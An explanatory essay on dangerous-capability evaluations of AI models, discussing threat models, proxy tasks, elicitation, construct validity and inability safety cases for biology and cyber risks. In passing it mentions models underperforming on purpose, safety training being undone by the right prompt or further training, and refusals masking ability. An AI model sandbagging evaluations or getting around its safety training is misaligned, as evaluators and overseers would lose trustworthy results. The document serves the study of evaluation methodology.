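# Whether dangerous capabilities must be presupposed when designing evaluations that measure them

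## What these evaluations do and what "presuppose" can mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could enable severe harm, through misuse by people or through the model's own actions. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests on new models, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The abilities tested include helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, and operating outside human control.

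A language model's abilities emerge in training and are not programmed one by one, so developers can often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Barnett and Thiergart make this point in *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the use of such tests in regulation.

"Capability" here means potential. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for misuse, defines a model's dangerous capability as its ability to move an adversary along a path to misuse. The definition leaves out realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, even an impressive skill is dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a believable route to harm. The same skill can therefore matter much more to a novice than to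 a trained virologist, who already has most of what the novice lacks.

### A test of help with failed experiments

Suppose a novice tries to produce a virus in a laboratory and the experiment fails. An experienced scientist might recognise a contaminated dish or a badly mixed sample, but the novice sees only that nothing grew. If an AI model can diagnose the failure from the novice's description, it lowers one of the barriers that keep untrained people from doing this work.

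OpenAI has a test for roughly this skill, TroubleshootingBench, introduced in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions for each. Each question introduces an error into the procedure and describes the resulting failure, and the model has to find and correct the error in a short answer. The procedures are not available online, and scientists who adapted one from a publication had to change at least several steps. OpenAI then gave the test to 12 other PhD experts and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 48.44% for Astra.

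Government testers at AISI have built a similar evaluation. The picture-based troubleshooting questions in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* come from problems a novice would meet while following a procedure, such as identifying colonies in a dish or reading an instrument. AISI first saw models do better than experts on these questions in mid-2025.

### From threat model to trigger

The developers' published safety plans share a procedure that Barnett and Thiergart break into four steps. Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, how, and where an AI system would help. In the example, a novice with access to a laboratory could cause the harm, and the AI system would help when experiments fail.

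Proxy tasks are safe or cheap substitutes for the dangerous task. Evaluators cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they ask about ordinary laboratory work instead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how much a model helps people do harm, warns that proxy results do not always predict what happens in real settings, especially when people and AI work together.

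The evaluators then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, through better prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. This is called elicitation, and it can change the result a good deal. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's early tests, Phuong (2024) reported that a few weeks of elicitation had raised scores by roughly another 30%.

In the last step, success on the proxy tasks triggers action. For instance, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk. Phuong described DeepMind's tests as meant to trigger some time before an ability becomes exploitable, and admitted that their link to the threat models was still "very rough".

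Barnett and Thiergart find that evaluators using this procedure implicitly infer that a model probably lacks the dangerous capability, and is safe to deploy, if they cannot make it do well on the proxies. That inference holds only if the threat models cover every relevant route to harm, success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task, and the elicitation is good enough. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. They doubt developers can do so for harm that an AI system causes on its own, because such a system might find routes that no human considered, or underperform on purpose.

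Developers also use tests to forecast what later models will do, by looking for precursors, the lesser abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind these forecasts. Three are the earlier assumptions about coverage of threats, validity of the proxies and adequate elicitation, now applied to future threats and to precursors. The other four are that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous ability, that the gap in computing power between the two is large enough for testers to catch the precursor before the dangerous ability arrives, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend all such assumptions, and to halt development where the defence fails.

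None of these ten assumptions is that the model has the dangerous capability. Most of them concern the quality of the test or the forecast. If the procedure favors any conclusion about the model, it is that the capability is absent, because a model that fails the proxies is cleared.

### Four meanings of "presuppose"

The people who write such a test have to choose a skill, a user and a standard of success before they begin. Since the test is meant to show whether a model has that skill, they can seem to be assuming the answer. This impression comes from the word "presuppose", which can mean at least four different things.

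One is having a description of the capability that specifies what would count as having it. For the laboratory example, the description might be that, given a novice's account of a failed experiment, the model identifies the error and a workable correction at least as often as a strong human expert. This description is equally usable whether or not the model has the skill.

Presupposing a capability can also mean supposing that the model has it in order to work out what a test would then show. A model that can troubleshoot should do well on procedures it has never seen. The evaluator also needs to suppose that the model lacks the skill. Such a model might do well on published procedures it had memorised and badly on unpublished ones, which is a good reason to collect procedures that are not online. The evaluator then looks for questions on which the two suppositions lead to different scores.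 The evaluator can hardly believe both suppositions, since they contradict each other.

Believing that the model has the capability is a separate matter. An evaluator who is quite sure that some small, old model cannot troubleshoot anything could still give it the same 156 questions and hold it to the same 36.4%. A colleague who expected the model to pass could agree to every detail of the test beforehand, and they could use the result to settle their disagreement.

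A real trial also shows that supposing a capability might exist helps researchers decide what to measure but doesn't produce the result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The researchers designed the whole trial around the possibility that the models would help, and even chose a one-sided statistical test, which could detect only an improvement. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

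The decision to run a test does involve some belief about the model. People rarely commit eight weeks and a laboratory to testing for something they have ruled out, so whoever funds a test usually thinks the capability is at least possible and the harm serious. That is a much weaker belief than thinking the model has the capability. Evaluators also make assumptions about things other than the model, such as the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which sorts potential attackers by skill and resources, notes that the software and laboratory equipment provided in a study reflect assumptions about the attacker, and recommends that evaluators justify them openly. If those assumptions are wrong, the test is poorly suited to its purpose, whatever its designers expected of the model.

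Finally, one can act as if the model had the capability. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. It strengthened the security around the model when it had concluded only that Astra *might* reach the "Critical" capability threshold for cyberattacks in its safety policy. Further testing put Astra over the threshold, but the precaution would have been sensible even if it hadn't, given what OpenAI knew at the time. Acting as if something is true requires a view about how bad it would be to be wrong, and a fairly small probability that it is true can be enough to justify doing so.

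Building any test involves describing a capability and supposing that a model has it. Neither step commits the evaluator to believing that the model has it, and neither does the precaution. Anyone who objects that evaluators "assume dangerous capabilities" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the description, the supposition, the belief or the precaution. An objection to the description may well be justified, because a description can be vague or can combine skills that don't belong together. But the fact that evaluators built a test doesn't show that they have already decided what the model can do.

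### Any system, or this model

The question "Does the capability exist?" is also ambiguous. It can mean whether any system has the capability or whether the model being tested has it.

For troubleshooting, the first question had an answer before anyone tested a model, because some people can do it. The test designer can therefore give the test to experts and use their scores to set the threshold. Setting a threshold is harder at higher levels of capability. OpenAI has begun to test for a higher level of biological capability, to learn whether models could contribute to dangerous biological design. In one of these tests, the model predicts how changes to a human protein will affect its function. After internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, OpenAI provisionally set the threshold at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. It says that setting such a threshold is difficult.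 These experts gave opinions about where the threshold should be, whereas the troubleshooting experts had provided scores. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI could thus build a test for a level that its strongest released model had not reached, but it had much less evidence for where to set the threshold.

A negative result for one model does not carry over to all systems, and the laboratory trial, which used AI models from mid-2025, shows how quickly such a result can become outdated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and then join them. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments, and only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the obstacle was hands-on skill. But many had requested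 several fragments and used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial is good evidence about the mid-2025 models as used by those novices, but researchers would have to repeat it to assess the models of late 2026.

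The inference also fails in the other direction. Astra beats the expert threshold on troubleshooting, but a smaller model may not, so a developer who wants to know about the smaller model has to test it.

### Two ways for a test to be wrong

A test can report a capability that the model lacks (a false positive) or miss one that it has (a false negative). The detection rate is the probability that the test finds the capability if the model has it. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the test reports the capability if the model lacks it.

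Suppose that 100 models take a troubleshooting test, and that 10 of them really have the skill. The test has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. On average the results would look like this:

| | Has the skill (10 models) | Lacks the skill (90 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above the threshold | 8 | 9 (false positives) |
| Scores below the threshold | 2 (false negatives) | 81 |

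Seventeen models pass, and fewer than half of them have the capability. Of the 83 that fail, 2 have it. An evaluator supposes that the capability is present to state the detection rate, and that it is absent to state the false-alarm rate. This is ordinary supposition, and neither rate shows whether a given model has the capability.

In the laboratory example, a model could produce a false positive by giving memorised answers, or a false negative by refusing to use a skill it has. Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench rises from 48.44% to 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals, so with a threshold of 50%, whether Astra passed would have depended on which score was used.

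What counts as an error also depends on how the capability is described. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in laboratory work, although so few people finished that a modest benefit remains possible, and those with AI models tended to get further through the steps. A model's pass on a question test is probably correct if the capability is helping a novice answer biology questions, but it may be a false positive if the capability is helping a novice finish the experiment.

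## What it is for a model to have a capability

Before testing whether a model can troubleshoot experiments, an evaluator needs some idea of what counts as having that ability. A single response does not show whether the model has it, because the model may have memorised the answer or refused to give it.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human ability, that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. On their "conditional analysis", a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried".

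### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning work with a simpler idea, that a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably does X. But a model can get things right by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is correct, but the model has not added the numbers. Real tests have the same problem. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as checking for shared words. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote so that those rules would give wrong answers.

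The word "tried" is meant to exclude such cases, and it implies nothing about a model's will or intentions. A model tries to do X, in this sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. Under Harding and Sharadin's test, the output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. A model that is adding will change its answer if 23 becomes 24, and keep it if "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that was told to answer 57 fails this test, because it still answers 57 when the sum is different. A model can also try to add and fail, as when it responds to the right features of the question but gets many sums wrong because it never carries the ten.

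"Reliably" means across a range of questions. A program that picked words at random would occasionally produce a perfect answer to any question, but nobody would say it had the ability to answer them. How much reliability to require depends on the capability. For some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may worry if the model does it in even one situation.

The background conditions are everything around the model that can affect its output. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function that its parameters compute. The wording of the prompt, the method of choosing each next word, the developer's standing instructions and any content filter all count as conditions. Put together, the definition is:

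A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across questions about X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X.

Because the definition requires only *some* set of conditions under which the model succeeds, finding one is enough to show that the model has a capability, but showing that it lacks the capability means ruling out every set.

To apply the definition, an evaluator writes many questions, sets a standard of success and a test for whether the model is trying, and runs the questions under several sets of conditions. The evaluator then discards the outputs that were not attempts and measures how often the rest succeed. In troubleshooting, planting a different error in the procedure is a change that matters, so it should change the model's diagnosis, while relabelling the sample tubes should not.

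Refusals are not attempts, so the conditional analysis excludes them. Suppose a model refuses 36 of the 156 troubleshooting questions and gets 60 of the other 120 right. It answered 38% of all the questions correctly, but 50% of those it attempted. On the conditional analysis, 50% is the better guide to what the model can do, unless it tended to refuse the harder questions, in which case 50% is too high. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

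They take a similar view of safety training. Training on human feedback makes a model much less likely to attempt harmful tasks, but they think it mostly doesn't change how well the model would do if it tried. Their evidence is that a little further training easily undoes safety training, and the right prompt can get around it. Likewise, if a perfect filter caught every harmful output, the product would lack the capability but the model inside it would still have it, and someone who stole the model could run it without the filter. An evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand whether to test the product or the model.

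A harder case, so far hypothetical, is safety training so thorough that the model never attempts the harmful task, whatever anyone types. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. Philosophers face the same problem with people who would succeed if they tried but who cannot try. One possible fix is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success, where "available" means roughly that the model has a real chance of producing it. Harding and Sharadin mention this fix without insisting on it, and they are not sure there is a definite answer to what would happen if such a model tried.

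The analysis also sets aside what people can do with a model's help, which is the concern of a threat model. A beginner might be able to write malware with help from a model that could not write it alone. The reverse is also possible, so even a correct verdict on the model's own ability answers only part of the question about misuse.

To use the conditional analysis, an evaluator has to specify the task, the standard of success and what counts as an attempt. The "if it tried" is a supposition of the kind described earlier. The evaluator supposes that the model attempts the task and uses the test to find out whether it would succeed.

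### Three accounts of a valid test

The conditional analysis does not settle what, if anything, inside a model makes it true that the model would succeed. Psychologists have long had a similar argument about what must be true for a test to measure a construct, which is a property, such as a person's reasoning ability, that nobody can observe directly and that testers infer from scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three answers and asks which suits language models.

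Denny Borsboom's causal account is the most demanding. On his account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. Reasoning, for instance, should correlate with working memory and only weakly with emotional intelligence. On this view, a test of reasoning is valid if its scores follow the expected pattern, and nobody has to show that there is a thing called reasoning in the head.

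Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane shifted the question to whether the conclusions people draw from test scores are justified. If a school uses a reading test to decide who needs extra lessons, Messick and Kane would ask whether evidence and reasonable assumptions support that use, not whether "reading ability" exists as a separate thing.

Borsboom's account gives the best support to the view that evaluators must presuppose the capability, because on this account, calling a test valid commits them to the existence of what it measures. A valid troubleshooting test, for example, would require that troubleshooting skill be a real attribute on which models differ, but not that the model being tested have much of it. Similarly, a thermometer works only if temperature is real, but it can still show that a patient has no fever. Evaluators can also build a test first and find out later whether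 it is valid.

### Freiesleben's case and the causal reply

Freiesleben thinks the causal account requires too much of language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He finds that Messick and Kane offer too little help in defining the construct. They also define validity so broadly, including even the ethical consequences of using a test, that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. Cronbach and Meehl's network gives the construct a meaning without requiring a claim about what exists.

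He wants researchers to write down the network before they build any test. They then build tests of narrow tasks, such as continuing a series of numbers, and check that these agree with other tests of the same task. They combine the results into a score for the capability and check whether, across many models, the score correlates with other capabilities as expected. If it doesn't, either the tests or the network must be wrong. He would usually suspect the tests first, because researchers are only beginning to develop rigorous ways of validating benchmarks. Changing the network instead would also change what the word "reasoning" means. For a starting network he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported map of human cognitive abilities, though he accepts that abilities in language models may be organised differently.

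The best reply from the causal side is that researchers can now look inside models, and in some they have found components that represent the Golden Gate Bridge or carry out addition. If someone found the parts of a model that produce its diagnoses of failed experiments, and could remove the skill by disabling them, it would be hard to deny that the capability exists in Borsboom's sense. Freiesleben answers that such findings are still fragmentary and mostly concern narrow behaviours, and that nobody has found a robust match between internal structure and something as broad as reasoning. That describes the evidence fairly, but it is a reason to wait for more evidence and does not show that the causal account is mistaken.

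He also considers two ways a defender of the causal account might retreat. One is to stop talking about measuring capabilities in language models. He finds this too restrictive, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do. The other is to say that a capability just *is* the behaviour, but then the causal account loses its point, since doing well on one test does not cause a model to do well on another.

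Borsboom raises the more troublesome objection that correlations, however large, are never enough to show that a test is valid. Freiesleben grants that correlations do not prove a cause, but replies that any causal structure will show up in them, so a test that fails to produce the expected correlations is of doubtful validity on either account.

The objection is stronger in dangerous-capability testing, because evaluators often want to know what will happen after someone changes the model or its surroundings, for example by removing a filter or training it further. A correlation across models in their released form may not hold after such a change, and knowing the mechanism would help predict whether it does.

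### From reasoning to laboratory troubleshooting

Freiesleben makes his case about reasoning, and only part of it carries over to dangerous capabilities.

Reasoning is abstract and people disagree about what it is, so he stresses clarifying its meaning. Finding a planted error in a written procedure is much closer to being directly observable. Kane distinguishes observable attributes from theoretical constructs, and holds that typically the theoretical constructs need a network. A broad label such as "able to help a novice make a biological weapon" needs one. That network should relate written troubleshooting to reading images, giving usable instructions and, above all, what novices then manage to do.

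No account of these relations is as well supported as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, and the evidence so far is mixed. AI models helped novices a great deal in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues but not significantly in the laboratory trial. Someone building a network would have to ask whether the measurements in one of the studies were poor or whether the two kinds of help belong to different constructs.

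Freiesleben answers the complaint that psychologists' networks are too thin by saying that it is easy to give the same language model many more tests. That is true of written questions, but not of trials in which novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

Finally, he allows that his approach would benefit from Messick and Kane's ideas when considering the legal or ethical implications of scores. Dangerous-capability tests already have such implications, since their results can delay a release or trigger new safeguards. So when a decision depends on a test of a narrow skill, the most useful question seems to be whether the score supports that decision, while the network is most useful for checking whether broad labels are justified. The accounts can be combined in this way, as some of the writers he cites propose.

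Applied to the troubleshooting test, the three accounts divide the work as follows:

| Account | What the evaluator assumes before testing | What the data can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (Borsboom) | Troubleshooting skill could be a real attribute of models and could cause their answers | Whether there is such an attribute, whether it drives the scores, and how much of it this model has |
| Network (Cronbach and Meehl) | A provisional set of relations, for example that scores rise with knowledge of laboratory methods and have little to do with skill at poetry | Whether those relations hold across models, and where this model falls |
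| Inferential (Messick and Kane) | A use for the score, such as deciding on safeguards, and the steps that lead from score to decision | Whether each step holds, for example whether novices can act on the advice of high-scoring models |

The test could also fail differently on each account. Suppose the question writers tended to plant errors by making a number implausibly large, and models learned to spot these numbers. The test would then be invalid on Borsboom's account, because something other than troubleshooting would be causing the scores. If the scores correlated with skill at poetry as strongly as with knowledge of laboratory methods, the network's predictions would fail, and the test might be measuring little more than general ability. And if the diagnoses were correct but too technical for novices to use, the inference from score to safeguards would fail, even though the model could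 troubleshoot.

### Treating a label as a thing

Philosophers use the term "reification" for the mistake of treating an abstract idea as a concrete thing. Readers can easily make this mistake when a table reports that a model scored 48% on troubleshooting, by thinking of troubleshooting as a quantity stored somewhere in the model.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, defends talking about capabilities as scientists talk about gravity or an object's centre of mass, which does no harm because the ideas work. He thinks a construct deserves this treatment if people share an understanding of what it means and have shown that their tests measure it. For AI, he cares most about whether the supposed capability predicts how a system will do on other tests and in use. The evidence also has to hold for the kind of subject being tested, since a dog would get nothing on a written intelligence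 test despite clearly having some intelligence.

Burden describes capabilities as hidden factors that cause differences in performance, and says this broadly corresponds to the conditional analysis. The fit seems loose, since a model might reliably succeed whenever it tried even if no single factor inside it corresponded to the skill.

Tests written for people carry a particular risk, according to Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who argue that developers should stop using them on AI. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. They call it an "ontological error" to read a language model's score on a human test as a human trait. Before doing so, researchers should check for measurement invariance, which means that subjects with the same level of the trait get the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to:

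P(score | trait level, group) = P(score | trait level)

Without this check, a model can appear to have a human personality on a personality test when it has only given the same answer to every item. Many of the items are scored in reverse, so identical answers put the model near the middle of the scale, where the average person also tends to be.

The same worry applies to the 36.4% troubleshooting threshold, which comes from human experts. An expert who scores that well probably has other laboratory skills, such as handling samples properly and noticing when something looks wrong. A model with the same score may have none of them. Evaluators can still use the threshold if they claim only that the model answers these written questions correctly as often as a strong expert does. To claim that the model has an expert's skill, they would need evidence that the test measures the same thing in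 models as in people.

The opposite mistake is to define a capability as whatever the test measures. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HELM, a large set of language-model tests. HELM's designers wanted to measure accuracy, and described it as an umbrella term for accuracy-like metrics. If "troubleshooting" meant a high score on TroubleshootingBench, no high score could be a false positive.

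### Could the system have it at all?

Liu and colleagues adapted Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD) from educational testing. Designers fill in a worksheet of 20 questions, describing and justifying each choice and giving evidence for it. Before they describe any test items, they have to consider whether the systems to be tested could in theory attain the capability.

This is the closest any of these frameworks comes to requiring designers to presuppose a capability, and it concerns only whether the capability is possible. Liu and colleagues' method requires only that models might have the ability being tested. At one point they define capabilities as constructs that the tested systems "are thought to exhibit or possess", which sounds like a belief that the systems have them, but elsewhere they write of abilities that models "exhibit or might exhibit".

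A text-only model could in principle troubleshoot a lab procedure in writing, because the task consists of reading and writing text. But it cannot move liquid between tubes, so a test that required it to carry out the procedure alone would be pointless. Designers who ask early whether a capability is attainable can avoid building tests that every system is bound to fail.

Designers who judge what a model could do from their impressions of current models may leave out tests they need. A team convinced that no model could diagnose a failed experiment would never write the test that might show that one could. It seems safer to rule out only tasks that a system's design makes impossible, such as reading an image when it accepts only text, and to test the rest.

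### The shape of a capability

Evaluators have to presuppose something about how a capability produces scores. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability is relying on a theory of what the capability is, usually without stating it.

Most benchmarks report the average number of correct answers. This amounts to classical test theory, in which a score is a true value plus random error. In item response theory, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difficulty of the question as well. A simple version is

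P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Two models with the same average can therefore get different ability estimates if one of them did better on the more informative questions. Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills and specify which skills each question needs, or add that some skills depend on others.

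Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to the same seven open-source models on eight tasks. Averaging and item response theory generally ranked the models alike, but one model with equal accuracy on two tasks got a lower ability estimate on the easier one. The two skill-based theories mostly agreed with each other, but one gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning. That theory included an extra skill, world knowledge, so poor answers about films and causes could be attributed to a lack of it instead of to weak social reasoning. Both theories used the same answers, so the difference came from the researchers' diagram of skills.

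They add that theories developed for people treat mistakes as random, but language models make systematic mistakes that depend on phrasing, settings and context. Testing only one phrasing of each question can therefore bias the result, however many questions there are.

In troubleshooting, the model has to find an error and correct it. Evaluators could treat these as one ability or two, and could give half marks or no marks for only finding the error. A model that finds every error but corrects none would score 50% under one rule and 0% under the other. Evaluators make such choices before testing, and the choices affect what the score means, but any model could still pass or fail. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators state these choices openly and, where possible, check whether their conclusions hold under a different theory.

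### An attempt to measure construct validity

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to identify the capabilities behind the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems in logic, language and everyday reasoning. It uses factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together.

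A standard analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. The factor correlated with the number of parameters in each model (R² = 0.474), and Kearns suspected that it largely reflected size rather than general ability. An alternative analysis assumed that size influences capabilities, and that capabilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing. It found two large factors instead of one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one accounting for 14%.

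Kearns presents the change as a benefit of separating capabilities from size, but the results don't fully support this. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to account for most of the change. The new factors still correlated with size, one of them more strongly than the original factor had (R² = 0.554).

Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on new tasks, leaving out each group of questions in turn and predicting the best models' scores on it from those of the weaker models. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. The new method beat the existing one on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap in the averages came from a single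 group.

The study gives Borsboom's objection some support. A factor can fit the correlations well and look like an ability even when it owes much to the number of parameters or the assumed shape of a curve. The study also shows how much data this kind of checking takes. Kearns had public results for thousands of models, whereas a developer with a private troubleshooting test may have results for only a handful, too few to distinguish troubleshooting from general ability in this way.

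## From a supposed harm to test tasks

Developers seldom have scores from enough models to check a private test statistically, so they mostly justify its tasks by deriving them from a particular harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows in detail how this could work for cyberattacks. A safety case, long used for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The template uses an inability argument, in which developers try to show that an AI system is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing, even with every safeguard removed. It is a proof of concept and doesn't assess any actual model.

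### From cyberattack to pass mark

The template starts from the claim that a system would pose no unacceptable cyber risk if released. No test could settle such a broad claim, so Goemans and colleagues break it down until they reach claims that a test result can support.

The safety case template first divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones, which don't. Developers can list the conventional attacks that matter most and test for them. They can't list novel attacks in advance, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release, with a plan for revising the safety case and, if necessary, taking the system offline.

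For conventional attacks, the developer writes threat models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" uses the system to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. Attackers range from novices to well-funded states, so there are many possible combinations. The developer has to test at least the "easiest" threat models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. The reasoning is that a system that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to be a serious concern in the other threat models.

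A threat model implies steps that the attacker has to complete. The two steps here are finding a flaw and exploiting it, and the evaluators treat each as a capability to test.

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station, so they need proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a "flag", usually a random string of characters. A computer can mark the challenges by checking whether the player has the string. One set covers finding flaws, for instance by identifying which file in a program contains one, and another covers exploiting them. Non-experts can attempt the challenges with the model's help, or the model can attempt them as an agent, working through many steps by itself. The template allows for testing both arrangements because an attacker with some technical skill could build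 such an agent and get more out of it than from a chat.

To pass, the system must not enable a technical non-expert to perform as well as someone in the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Evaluators therefore need to know how both groups do on the challenges with only an internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 15% of the challenges and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts using the model solve 25%, the model has helped them, but the claim of inability still stands because they remain below 40%. The developer then has to defend treating the smaller gain as acceptable. A pass mark based on skill also fails to detect a model that lets people attack more often without making them more skilled. Goemans and colleagues leave this gap for further research.

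They would prefer to set the threshold by experiment, but volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers. They also warn that a developer under commercial pressure could be tempted to choose tasks on which its system does badly. They suggest outside review of the tasks as one remedy.

### The conditional behind the test

Goemans and colleagues count proxy tasks as adequate if falling short on them implies that the threat model is of no concern. Put the other way round, the design needs the following conditional:

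If a model could help a non-expert attack infrastructure in this way, it would pass these challenges.

Suppose that a model able to help cause the harm would pass a set of challenges. If this is true and the model fails them, it follows that the model couldn't help. Evaluators can reason this way without believing that the model could help, since an inability argument concludes that it couldn't.

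Support for the conditional also comes mainly from sources other than the model being tested. Before the model exists, evaluators can measure how well people of known skill do on the challenges and ask experts how closely the challenges resemble the steps of a real attack.

If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, evaluators can statistically predict its score on other questions drawn from the same set. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that it is unclear how much a capability shown in one context will transfer to another. A power company's network isn't drawn from the same set as capture-the-flag challenges, so evaluators who use scores on those challenges to predict whether a model could attack the network must judge that the two are similar in the ways that matter.

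In the template, each claim is either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They suggest giving each claim a probability and working out how confident to be in the whole argument. Suppose a developer is 90% confident of each of five claims: that the list of threats is complete, that the tasks resemble those threats, that the pass marks are right, that the elicitation was adequate, and that nobody made a serious mistake in running the test. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all five claims are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If one of them is false, the system might still be safe, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

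### When there is another route to the harm

A test can miss a dangerous model if the model could help bring about the harm without having the tested skill. Suppose that 100 models could each help a non-expert attack a power grid, 70 of them by finding and exploiting software flaws and 30 only by writing messages that trick employees into giving up their passwords. If a test of finding and exploiting software flaws detects 90% of the first group and none of the second, it detects 63 of the 100 models. A better test of the same skill could detect at most 70. To detect more, the evaluators would have to add a test of deception.

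The template allows for such a test, because it lists messages tailored to deceive particular people among the possible methods of attack, but someone still has to include the test. Some methods are secret for national security reasons, so a developer may need help from government to know what it has left out.

Evaluators can also miss a route to harm because of what the attacker already has. CSIS compares an attacker's money, skills and equipment to rungs already in place on a ladder, to which an AI model may add the missing ones. Someone who has bought the details of an unrepaired flaw needs help only with exploiting it, so a model that fails every flaw-finding challenge might still be dangerous in that person's hands. A step can be necessary for the harm without the model having to supply it. The worked example accounts for this by requiring the system to fall short on both sets of challenges.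 An evaluator who assumed that failing one set was reassuring enough, because both steps are necessary, would miss the danger.

CSIS wants evaluators to state what the attacker starts with, which bottleneck the model eases, and what human help and physical constraints remain. These details make it easier to notice when a test covers only one kind of attacker.

The rule about testing the easiest threat models has a similar weakness. It assumes that attacks that are easy for people are also easy for AI models, or at least that models don't become capable of hard attacks before easy ones. A model might analyse a complicated program better than most professionals and still fail at a simple attack because it can't operate an awkward piece of software. Goemans and colleagues say only that a serious concern elsewhere is "unlikely" if the system fails on the easy cases, and a developer relying on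 the rule would need evidence that it holds.

### What has changed since 2024

When Goemans and colleagues wrote their template, no language model release had led to a novel kind of cyberattack, and they called threats from autonomous AI systems speculative. AISI, the UK institute that collaborated on the template, already expected it to become less useful. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* explains that confidence in the argument should fall as a system's scores approach the thresholds, because doubts about the tasks and the pass marks then matter more. If the dangerous level is thought to be 40%, an error of a few points in that threshold could change the conclusion for a system that scores 38%, but not for one that scores 5%.

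The strongest models are now too capable for an inability argument about cyberattacks to work. OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra above its "Critical" cyber threshold, so it can hardly argue that Astra is safe because it is incapable of them.

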